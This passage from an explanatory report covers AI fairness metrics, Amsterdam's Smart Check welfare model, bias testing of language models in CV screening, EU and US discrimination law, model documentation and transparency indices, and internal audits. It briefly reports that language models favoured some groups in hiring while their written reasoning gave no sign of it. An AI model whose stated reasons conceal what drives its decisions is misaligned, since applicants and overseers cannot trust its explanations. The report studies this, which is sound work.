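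*Measuring the right thing* (2025) describes how to choose a fairness metric openly, by working down from a conception of fairness, much as in the value hierarchy. One example starts from John Rawls's theory of justice and arrives at equal false positive rates, because those errors harm applicants most. The appropriate metric can change with the use. Bell and colleagues describe a school that predicts which pupils may fail so that it can offer them tutoring. Being flagged helps these pupils, so the main concern is those the tool misses.

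Teams can also make the choice without noticing it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that the moral meaning of group metrics is often hidden in their technical implementation. An engineer who accepts a toolkit's default metric has taken a position on whose errors matter.

The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks most of this dilemma is an illusion. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) argues that of the proposed statistical criteria, only calibration might be necessary for fairness, because a perfectly fair predictor can violate all the others. In a simplified version of his coin-flip example, each person holds a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads, and the predictor reads the mark. In one room, half the coins are marked 90% and half 10%. In the other, half are marked 60% and half 40%. The predictor says "heads" for any coin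 above 50%. Half the coins in each room should land heads, so the base rates are equal. But among people whose coins land tails, the predictor wrongly says "heads" for 10% in the first room and 40% in the second. Nobody could predict better, and it is hard to see how the predictor has treated anyone unfairly.

Hedden's coin example shows that unequal error rates don't prove unfairness, though he accepts that they may still be some evidence of it. But he is judging only the predictions, not the decisions people make with them. A false prediction of heads doesn't harm the person with the coin, while a false fraud alert can lead to an official visiting a benefit claimant's home. The example also labels each coin with its true probability of heads, and no one knows a claimant's true probability of fraud.

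Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, points out that everybody belongs to many groups, so a risk score can be calibrated for some of them and not for others. A 70% score might be accurate on average for women and for men, but much too high for single mothers. Hu shows that calibration can make a score mean the same thing for everyone, as its supporters say it does, only if the score is calibrated in every group a person belongs to, which only a perfect predictor could achieve. She argues that other group measures have the same problem.

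Sharad Goel, who also studies algorithmic fairness, objects that forcing error rates to match can harm the groups the rule was meant to protect, according to the abstract of his talk in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*. He would often prefer to treat people with similar risks similarly. His objection is a good reason to be careful with equal error rates, but his alternative is also a moral principle. These objections don't make the choice a technical one, but they do show that some choices are better than others, so calling it a value judgement shouldn't end the discussion.

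### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fair AI system for welfare checks, called Smart Check, and let journalists examine it. The city started designing it in 2019, the year the Netherlands learned that officials, aided by an algorithm, had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The Pulitzer Center published the article by MIT Technology Review and its partners as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). One partner, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, also published its own analysis of the data.

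Smart Check was meant to take over from caseworkers in deciding which applications go to investigators. Engineers trained it on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model that lets staff see how each characteristic affects the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 were flagged for investigators, who could ask for bank statements or visit people's homes. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check the flag, another would investigate and a third would make the final decision.

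Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Who did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
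| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who gave no cause for investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It rejected equalising the share of flags that were wrong, which it considered too focused on efficiency. The city's choice is defensible, but it has the odd effect that applicants who gave no cause for investigation can face a higher risk in one group than in the other. The figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data gave no such cause. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of each group, the city would have met its goal, yet the risk for these applicants would have been about 26% in the Dutch group and 35% in the non-Dutch group.

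By the city's own measure, the first version was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

Engineers then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less. Among cases that had not, they did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between a non-Western background and a problem application. On the test data, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared. But the gap between parents and non-parents, which the city had not checked, grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally,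 had warned that the model might treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women.

In 2023 the city ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model's bias had reversed. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. With so few applications, chance could explain part of this. The model was also no better than caseworkers at finding problem applications, and it sent more people to investigators than the city had hoped. One likely reason for the extra referrals is that the 0.56 cut-off was too low, since more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of real applicants. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. It had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the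 consultancy Deloitte.

Smart Check missed the one fairness target the city had set, and it didn't find more problem applications either. Chouldechova's impossibility theorem doesn't explain this failure. It proves that certain gaps can't all be zero, but several of them can still shrink together. The theorem therefore doesn't support Lighthouse Reports' comparison of the work to whack-a-mole, in which reducing one kind of bias always increases another.

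The people involved disagree about the lesson. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping the pilot meant going back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than officials.

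De Zwart thinks the city used every tool that responsible AI recommends, but that the project was "fundamentally a bad idea". The Participation Council, whose 15 members included welfare recipients and their advocates, reached a similar view in March 2022. Its comments had already led the city to drop some variables, including age, but it wanted the experiment to end. It wrote that scoring everybody was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hilde Weerts, who studies algorithmic fairness, suggests in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

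Berkers and Chen are right that the caseworkers' bias didn't go away, and the city has repeatedly postponed its promised report on it. But the council had asked whether the city should score applicants at all, and nobody could decide that by testing for bias. The city deserves credit for running a pilot that could fail and then stopping, when many organisations would have kept the software and changed the metric.

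### Testing models that write

Smart Check gave each applicant a score, so anyone who knew the outcomes could count its mistakes. Companies test similar tools in much the same way, by splitting past cases by group and comparing the results. Bell and colleagues found that bias-reduction methods usually enforce only one or two metrics at a time. *Embracing Contradiction*, a 2025 paper, argues that conflicts between metrics need not stand in the way of responsible AI. Tracking several metrics seems sensible, provided the team decides beforehand which one can stop a release. Otherwise the team can report whichever is most flattering.

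A language model is harder to test because tasks such as writing a reference letter or giving career advice have no single right answer. Testers often send the same request many times, changing only a name or another clue to the person's sex or ethnicity. If the model answers yes or no, they compare how often it says yes for each group. If it writes text, they have people or another model look for differences in tone, content or quality.

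OpenAI used this approach in *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024). Its researchers changed users' names and had a second language model check the replies for harmful stereotypes. Fewer than 1% of the differences linked to names reflected such a stereotype. This is reassuring, but the method misses any stereotype the second model doesn't detect, and even a low rate affects many people across a very large number of chats.

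In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave commercial and open models CVs that suggested different races and sexes, and asked whether to interview each candidate. In simple tests, an instruction not to discriminate seemed to be enough to prevent bias. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and a demand for only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%. The models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, but their written reasoning gave no sign of this.

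The researchers then found the patterns inside the models that corresponded to race and sex, and neutralised them. This usually brought the differences below 1%, and always below 2.5%. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so 12% is not a current figure, but the testing method still matters. A software firm may test its CV tool with a bare prompt and pass it, and an employer may then bring the bias back by pasting in its own job advert.

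The direction of the bias can also change. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) used a different kind of language model to match CVs to jobs and found that it favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests. An employer therefore can't rely on a general finding about "AI bias" and has to test the tool it uses.

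Swapping the names on CVs tests whether a screening tool treats applicants equally, but it can't measure the tool's error rates. To know how often the tool rejects good candidates from each group, the employer would have to know how well the rejected applicants would have done the job, which it doesn't know because it never hired them. It could ask recruiters to judge a sample of rejected CVs without seeing the scores, but that would measure the tool's agreement with recruiters, who have biases of their own.

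### Indirect discrimination and sensitive data in the EU

EU law covers discrimination that nobody intended. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of one sex or ethnic origin, or another protected group, at a particular disadvantage. The rule is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary to achieve it. An employer that rejects anyone with a long career gap might have to justify its rule this way, since women take more career breaks to care for children. EU law sets no fixed threshold like the four-fifths rule, so a court has to judge how large a disadvantage is too large.

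Companies that test for indirect discrimination face a conflict between fairness and privacy. Data on sex, age and nationality are fairly easy to use, and Amsterdam tested for all three. Data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation have special protection under EU law, and companies generally can't process them without explicit consent or another specific exception. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows developers of high-risk systems to use these specially protected data to find and correct bias if they can't do so effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymous data. They must restrict access, document why they need the data, and delete them once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to deployers and to other AI systems.

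Outsiders can sometimes test a system without seeing anyone's personal data. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that data protection law barred Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned only totals. The journalists had to trust the officials, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

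### The American retreat from disparate impact

In US law, "disparate impact" is roughly what EU law calls indirect discrimination, and "disparate treatment" means treating people differently because of their group. Disparate-impact cases under Title VII, the employment section of the 1964 Civil Rights Act, have gone through three steps. First, the worker shows that a specific practice causes a significant statistical disparity. The employer can then answer that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. The worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

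In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department went further and published a legal opinion that called the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional. In its view, disparate-impact law covers only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, reports for Courthouse News that the opinion would change each step:

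- Workers would have to show that the practice itself caused the disparity, and not some outside factor.
- Employers would only have to show that a practice was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose.
- The alternative would have to be less problematic and just as effective for the employer.

The opinion's best argument is that employers who fear a bad ratio may start making decisions by race. This worry is realistic, because a firm whose CV tool has an impact ratio of 0.71 could most easily fix it by lowering the cut-off for one group. Title VII forbids employers to use different cut-offs by race or sex, so a cautious employer can feel trapped between the two rules. But it has lawful options, such as dropping a criterion that the job doesn't require.

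Former agency leaders have criticized the legal reasoning. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC rescinds 40 year old guidance*, they argue that the Supreme Court has long treated both kinds of claim as compatible, and that the Justice Department relied heavily on an opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined. Former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the legal question for any screening tool is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" An employer that can't explain why its software rejects people will struggle to show that it does.

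An intent requirement fits AI badly. The software firm trained its tool on past hiring decisions, so the tool can exclude people even if nobody at the firm wanted it to. If the rejected applicant had to prove that the firm probably intended to discriminate, ignorance would be a fairly good defence, and the firm would have less reason to test the tool.

Federal agencies have been following the new line:

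- The EEOC's enforcement plan for 2025–2029 shifts its attention from disparate impact to disparate treatment, according to AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission*.
- The federal government's personnel office removed the Uniform Guidelines from its own rules on 31 July 2026. NT Lakis expects little practical effect on private employers.
- The FTC also gave up disparate-impact cases, saying they exceeded its authority and effectively required companies to make decisions based on race, as Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reported.
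- The EEOC plans to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review reported a target of November 2026 for the final decision and January 2027 for it to take effect. The plan then went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Title VII still applies. The Justice Department's opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind the courts, and workers can still bring their own cases. DLA Piper's *US federal* therefore advises employers to keep monitoring for adverse impact. The rejected applicant's main loss is the help an agency would probably have given her. An agency could have demanded the results for thousands of applicants, but she has only her own rejection and would have to sue before she could make the employer hand over the rest.

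## Transparency: what is disclosed, to whom and for what use

A company that tests its software for fairness still has to decide who gets to see the results. Customers, regulators and rejected applicants may all ask for "transparency", but they don't need the same thing. The word covers at least four kinds of disclosure:

| Kind | What the company discloses | Who mainly needs it | What they can do with it |
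|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | That people are dealing with an AI system, or looking at something it made | Anyone who meets the system | Ask for a human, or double-check what they read |
| Documentation | What a system is for, how its makers built and tested it, and where it fails | Deployers, researchers, regulators | Choose a system, plan their own tests, rule out unsuitable uses |
| Explanation | The reasons for one decision | The person it affects | Correct a mistake, appeal, or do better next time |
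| Openness about process | How the company reviews its AI, and what goes wrong | Regulators, investors, journalists | Judge whether the checks work, and press for better ones |

Suppose a bank uses software to score loan applications, and it refuses a woman who wants to borrow $10,000. Her credit file still lists as unpaid a $4,000 debt that she repaid two years ago. When she complains, the bank sends her the software's complete model card, which describes its training data and error rates. None of this helps her, because the mistake is in her file. If the bank had sent her one sentence naming the unpaid debt as the reason, she could have had the file corrected.

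That sentence would be almost useless to a regulator who wants to know whether the bank refuses women more often than men, because the regulator needs results for thousands of applicants. A company can therefore publish a great deal without giving the person who asked the information they need.

The information people need about an AI system also depends on their role and what they are using it for. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers. All three groups cared most about accuracy and privacy. Users placed more value than the other groups on seeing the sources for an answer, while policymakers put more weight on training data and independent audits. For an everyday question, 12% of users put the system's limits among the three most useful things to know, compared with 44% for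 a health question.

### Cards and datasheets

Most documentation takes the form of a card or datasheet. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, which record a dataset's origin, contents, suitable uses and limits. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which describe a model's intended uses, test results and limits. The cards break down the results by group so that readers can see whether a model fails more often for some people than for others.

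Two later types of document cover more than the model. A system card describes a model together with the safeguards and other software around it, and an application card describes a finished product. The bank might have a datasheet for its old loan records, a model card for the scoring model, a system card for the model and its filters, and an application card for the program that loan officers use.

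Smith and colleagues cite an audit of more than 32,000 model cards that found the information uneven and often lacking. The largest developers, by contrast, publish cards that are too long. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns the documents into trading cards so that people can compare them, lists the model card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 28,000 words, or nearly two hours of reading.

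Free Systems' entry on Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, begins with the model's abilities. It gives a score of 99.9 on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a model works out unfamiliar games compared with people, and highlights advanced mathematics. It also reports that Astra left substantial work unfinished in tests of business processes. That result should matter much more than the game score to a bank that wants to use Astra to read loan applications.

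The bank could not learn from general results like these how often Astra would misread its own customers' payslips, so it would have to test that itself. It would also struggle to find out whether the model it is paying for is still the one OpenAI tested.

The month before Astra came out, *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined this second problem at nine companies that sell access to their models, including OpenAI. Seven of the nine published safety results with numbers, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that customers were using the model described in the safety documents. A provider can change a model's hidden instructions, safety filters or request routing without changing the model's name. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through several versions of the underlying model.

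Five of the nine companies document how customers can stay on a fixed version. The bank should use this option where it can, although the provider might still change the filters around the model. One person did the scoring from public documents and a co-author checked the evidence, so another team might score a few items differently. The finding that there was no link at all between tests and service is harder to dismiss, because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples.

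### Explaining one decision

It is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, but this depends on the type of software. If a bank's model only adds points for income and subtracts them for debts, a loan officer can see exactly why an applicant was rejected. A large neural network combines its inputs in ways that nobody can read directly, so engineers use other methods to estimate which inputs mattered.

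The most common approach, feature attribution, gives each input, such as income, a number for how much it raised or lowered the score. Two popular methods are LIME and SHAP. With LIME, engineers make many slightly altered copies of an application, record the score for each, and fit a simple formula that roughly matches those scores. SHAP uses an idea from game theory for dividing a reward among players who earned it together.

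Here is how SHAP would work for a loan score with only two inputs and a pass mark of 50:

| What the software takes into account | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither input (the average applicant) | 60 |
| Her income only | 50 |
| Her recorded debt only | 55 |
| Both | 35 |

If we add income first, it lowers the score by 10 points, from 60 to 50. If we add it after debt, it lowers the score by 20, from 55 to 35. The average is 15, so SHAP gives income a value of −15. Debt lowers the score by 5 if it comes first and by 15 if it comes second, so its value is −10. The two values add up to −25, the difference between her score of 35 and the average applicant's 60.

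The work grows quickly with more inputs. The 15 characteristics in Amsterdam's Smart Check would make 32,768 combinations, so software often estimates the values.

A value of −15 for income compares her with the average applicant. It doesn't mean that a pay rise would add 15 points, and the bank would get different numbers if it compared her with people who got loans. The value also doesn't show that income is fair to use or that the figure in her file is right. Income has the larger value here, so a bank that reported only the main reason wouldn't mention the debt that she had already repaid.

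Smith and colleagues cite a study in which data scientists over-trusted and misused popular interpretability tools, whose charts often gave them a false sense of security. Loan applicants would probably do no better with the same charts, since they have less training and more at stake.

A more useful explanation for the applicant would describe a change that would have altered the result. Without the recorded debt, for example, she would have scored 50 and passed. She can check the debt against her own records without understanding the model. The bank would still need to choose carefully which change to describe, because there are usually several, and some, such as being ten years younger, are impossible to act on.

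A language model's explanation of its own decision is not a reliable account of how it reached that decision. In the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, the models favoured some groups, but their written reasoning gave no sign of it. For decisions as important as loans, a bank may do better with a simpler model whose reasons its staff can read directly, even if it predicts slightly less well.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

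The best-known measure of documentation covers general-purpose models, also called foundation models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 36 concern its use, such as who uses it and how the company enforces its rules.

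Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. They settled their disagreements by discussion. The companies could then respond, and their responses raised the average score by nearly 10 points.

| Company | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Rose |
| Writer | 72 | Rose |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Fell by less than 10 |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 |
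| Google | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New |
| Meta | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | 26 | New |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney | 14 | New |
| xAI | 14 | New |

Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models. Only four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. None disclosed how much a model's test questions overlapped with its training data, which matters because a model can do well on questions it has already seen. Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee that a company is open about anything else, as the scores of DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba show.

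The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The apparent fall in 2025 is hard to interpret because the researchers changed the test. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and several became stricter. In 2024, for instance, a company could earn a point with an incomplete description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

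Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed its energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Companies also cooperated less with Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which reports that 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. Microsoft, which publishes its own long transparency report, was among those that declined.

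Better evidence comes from *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), which applied the same 24 indicators about pretraining, the main stage of training, to 41 releases of models with public weights. It compared each release with the previous one in the same family. Disclosure fell in 11 of 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed level in seven. Meta named its data sources and the share of each in its report on the first Llama model, but not in its later reports. The sample was not random, so these counts may not hold for the whole industry, but they show that a company's disclosure can fall even when the criteria stay the same.

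A ranking also depends on what the researchers ask. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions based on the EU AI Act's documentation rules. The average was 64%, and two of Meta's Llama 3.2 models got 74%. The Index covered the newer Llama 4 and used different questions. Neither ranking measures whether anyone could use the information, or whether a refused applicant would get a reason.

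### What the law requires

The EU has made notice compulsory. Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) divides the duties as follows:

- Providers must design systems so that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI. They must also add machine-readable marks to content that AI has generated or altered.
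- Deployers must tell people about deepfakes, and about AI-written text on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed. They must also tell people when they use systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data.

Exceptions include software that only corrects spelling and grammar. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Companies can use a voluntary code to show that they comply. The code has one section on marking and detection for providers and another on labels for deployers, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

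A label alone is not enough to mark AI-generated content, because someone can crop it out. Microsoft combines watermarks with provenance metadata, a verifiable record of where a piece of content came from. This should help newspapers and platforms identify fakes, but only those made with tools that add the marks.

Article 50 would do little for the loan applicant. If a chatbot took her application, its provider would have had to make sure she knew that. The duty wouldn't cover the software that scored her afterwards, because she never dealt with it directly, and she wouldn't learn about the debt from a notice that AI was involved. Credit scoring can also count as high-risk under the Act, which brings other duties.

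For general-purpose models, the EU mostly requires documentation. Its separate code of practice for these models has a transparency chapter, and companies that sign it agree to document their models and supply the information to regulators and to businesses that build on the models. The chapter only encourages them to consider publishing this information. By the time of the Index, seven of the 13 companies it covers had signed the whole code, xAI had signed part of it, and Meta and four others had not signed at all. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the Index, also helped write the code, so the Index is not fully independent evidence of how well the code works.

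Since 2 August 2025, providers of new general-purpose AI models have had to publish a summary of their training content (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026), whether or not they signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. The AI Office issued a template for the summary nine days before the requirement took effect, and penalties became possible a year after it did.

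California has a similar law for generative AI. AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that addresses twelve topics, including data sources, intellectual property and personal information (Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). The law also covers companies that substantially modify or fine-tune someone else's model (Morrison Foerster, *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*, 2026), and the state might enforce it through its unfair competition law.

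*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) considers an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained its Grok model on her drawings. A summary of the training data might give her the name of a dataset and the dates of collection. The law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works, so the summary could help her investigate but wouldn't tell her whether her drawings were used.

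xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to halt enforcement, finding that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win on free speech or its other constitutional claims, as Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reported. The appeal court heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later. Lawfare notes that the ruling may shape how courts treat other AI transparency laws, since American courts treat compelled disclosure as a question of free speech.

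### Does disclosure make companies accountable?

People who argue for these laws often assume that companies which have to disclose more will behave better. The argument has four steps:

1. A company publishes information that is true and relevant.
2. Someone outside the company finds it and understands it.
3. That person can do something the company would rather avoid, such as change supplier, sue or press for a new law.
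4. The company expects this and behaves better in advance.

Outsiders often can't check whether the information companies disclose is true. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms of service that restricted benchmarking, or restricted competitive uses in ways that might discourage independent tests. They propose legal protection for tests in the public interest. This reform would be fairly easy to make, and without it readers have to take much of a system card on trust.

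A common objection is that nobody reads the documents. In Smith and colleagues' survey, only 32% of users had heard of model cards, compared with 76% of builders. The share among the general public is probably lower, because the researchers recruited most users through an online research platform. Just 28% of users thought current transparency practices reflected their needs very well.

Most people don't read company accounts either, yet they benefit because analysts and journalists do. AI is also making such reading easier. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent and their own staff search for information on six companies. For five of them, the agent found relevant material the staff had missed more often than the staff found material the agent had missed. The staff still had to remove irrelevant findings. This answers the objection well for documentation, but not for explanations, because no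 analyst will look into why a bank refused one woman.

Readers may also be unable to act on what they learn. The three most open companies in the Index all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that these customers take on some of a model's risks and so ask harder questions before they buy. Amazon, which they also class as selling to businesses, scored only 39, so customer pressure can't be the whole explanation. The loan applicant has much less power than those customers and can do little except try another bank. Publication can still help people with more power, as when the FTC asked AI companies for their marketing materials and privacy policies.

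The last step has the least evidence behind it. In 2024 companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators after the Index team asked them to, so public scoring can change what companies publish. The Index can't show whether scoring changes how they build AI, because it measures only disclosure. Cooperation fell the following year, which suggests that embarrassment is a weak and temporary pressure.

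Companies object that disclosure would give away their secrets. xAI argues that its datasets are valuable because they are not public, which is plausible, since rivals could copy a good choice of data. IBM disclosed enough for outsiders to replicate its training data and still sells its models, although a leading company may have more to lose. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) counters that transparency laws can break the information monopolies of large technology companies and help people make informed choices. Companies could show auditors what they withhold from the public, as with the CV tool, and IBM already gives outside parties access to its data.

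Security is a better reason for secrecy, but it justifies less than companies sometimes suggest. Anthropic and Google both cited security when they withheld other information, yet both described their protections against model theft in enough detail to earn the point. Applicants might also game a bank's software, as they might the CV tool, so the bank would need to check the income they report. But an applicant who raises her score by paying off a real debt has done what the bank wanted.

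## Accountability: who can demand an explanation and impose consequences

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. The forum can be a manager, a court, a parliament or a journalist. Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, was writing about EU institutions, but the definition works equally well for companies. Publishing information about an AI system doesn't meet this definition by itself, because it doesn't oblige anyone to answer questions about the system.

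Dignum's principle of accountability calls for an explanation but includes no consequences for a bad one. Bovens argues that without possible consequences, whoever gives the explanation is only volunteering information. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and they can come from someone other than the body that receives the explanation. A national audit office usually can't punish a ministry that wastes money, but parliament can put pressure on the minister after reading the audit.

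Companies often treat accountability as naming an owner. Suppose the software firm's records list a product manager as the "accountable owner" of its CV tool. She is accountable in Bovens's sense only if somebody has the right to question her and she may face consequences if her answers are poor. *Who's in control of your business?* (Vincze, 2026) uses "accountability theater" to describe human reviewers who lack the time, training or authority to challenge an AI system. The description is fair, although Vincze runs a company that sells AI governance services and so gains if executives worry about this.

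Bovens also distinguishes accountability from consultation, which happens before a decision. Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council about Smart Check, then ran the pilot against the council's wishes. The council had some influence on the design, but that did not give it the power to make the city answer for what it did afterwards.

### What four forums can see and do

An AI company may have to answer to several forums, which differ in what they can find out and what consequences they can impose.

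| Forum | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own board or review body | Code, training data, internal messages, the staff themselves | Stop a release, move money, dismiss a manager |
| An outside auditor | Whatever the company or the law lets it see, often only the system's outputs | Report what it finds, or refuse to approve the system |
| A regulator | Little at first, but it can demand documents and testimony | Investigate, fine or sue |
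| The people affected | Their own result, and any notice they got | Complain, go to the press, or sue if they can find grounds |

Suppose the CV tool takes points off people who have cared for a sick parent. The firm's directors could find this out within days by asking an engineer to compare scores, but they also want to sell the tool. An outside auditor could detect this by submitting pairs of CVs, if anyone had thought to test for it. A regulator could demand the scores, but it would need a reason to look. The rejected applicant has the strongest interest in finding out, but she can see only that she was rejected.

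A forum inside the company can see the most, but it also has the most to lose if the explanation is damaging. One way around this is to have insiders record what they find and give outsiders the power to read those records later.

### An audit from the inside

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, designed a five-stage procedure for audits by a company's own staff. Eight of the nine researchers worked at Google. They point out that outside auditors typically arrive after launch and can only give a system inputs and examine its outputs, while internal auditors can examine the training data and earlier versions of the model before anyone is harmed.

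| Stage | What the auditors do | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Check what the product is for and whom it might harm | Requirements and a statement of principles from the product team; an ethical review and a social impact assessment from the auditors |
| Mapping | Find out who built what, interview them, and start listing possible failures | Maps of the people and the system; interview findings |
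| Artifact collection | Gather the existing paperwork and find the gaps | A checklist; model cards and datasheets |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, starting with the biggest risks | Test results; a chart ranking risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles, and recommend changes | A final risk analysis, a repair plan written with the engineers, a design history file and a summary report |

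Raji and colleagues apply this to two invented products. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. At the scoping stage, the worst outcome seems to be an annoyed customer. During mapping, the auditors use a method from safety engineering to list the ways the booth could fail, and realise that it would shut out people who don't smile in the expected way, including some autistic people. The datasheet then shows that less than a quarter of the faces in the training data belong to people over 45, and tests confirm that the booth works less well for some groups. The company could go ahead if the engineers trained the booth on more varied faces and left the smile trigger off unless a customer turns it on.

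The other product screens children for risk of abuse. A false alarm could break up a family, and a missed case could end in a child's death. Here the audit might lead the company to delay or abandon the project.

The design history file may be the most useful of these documents. Medical device makers must keep one, and it lets someone reconstruct years later who decided what and on what evidence. If the FTC had such a file for each model it is now asking about, its investigators would have much less to piece together from marketing materials.

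Raji and colleagues ask how close to equal a system's results for different groups must be, but they don't give a figure. They also leave each company to decide which products to audit. Because the photo booth and the screening tool are imaginary, the paper can't show that audits improve real products. Internal auditors can question and judge a product, but the company's leaders decide whether to act on the findings. The researchers acknowledge that these auditors share the company's interests and could end up managing its reputation.

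### New York City's audits of hiring tools

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen applicants or choose whom to promote. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates it uses the tool.

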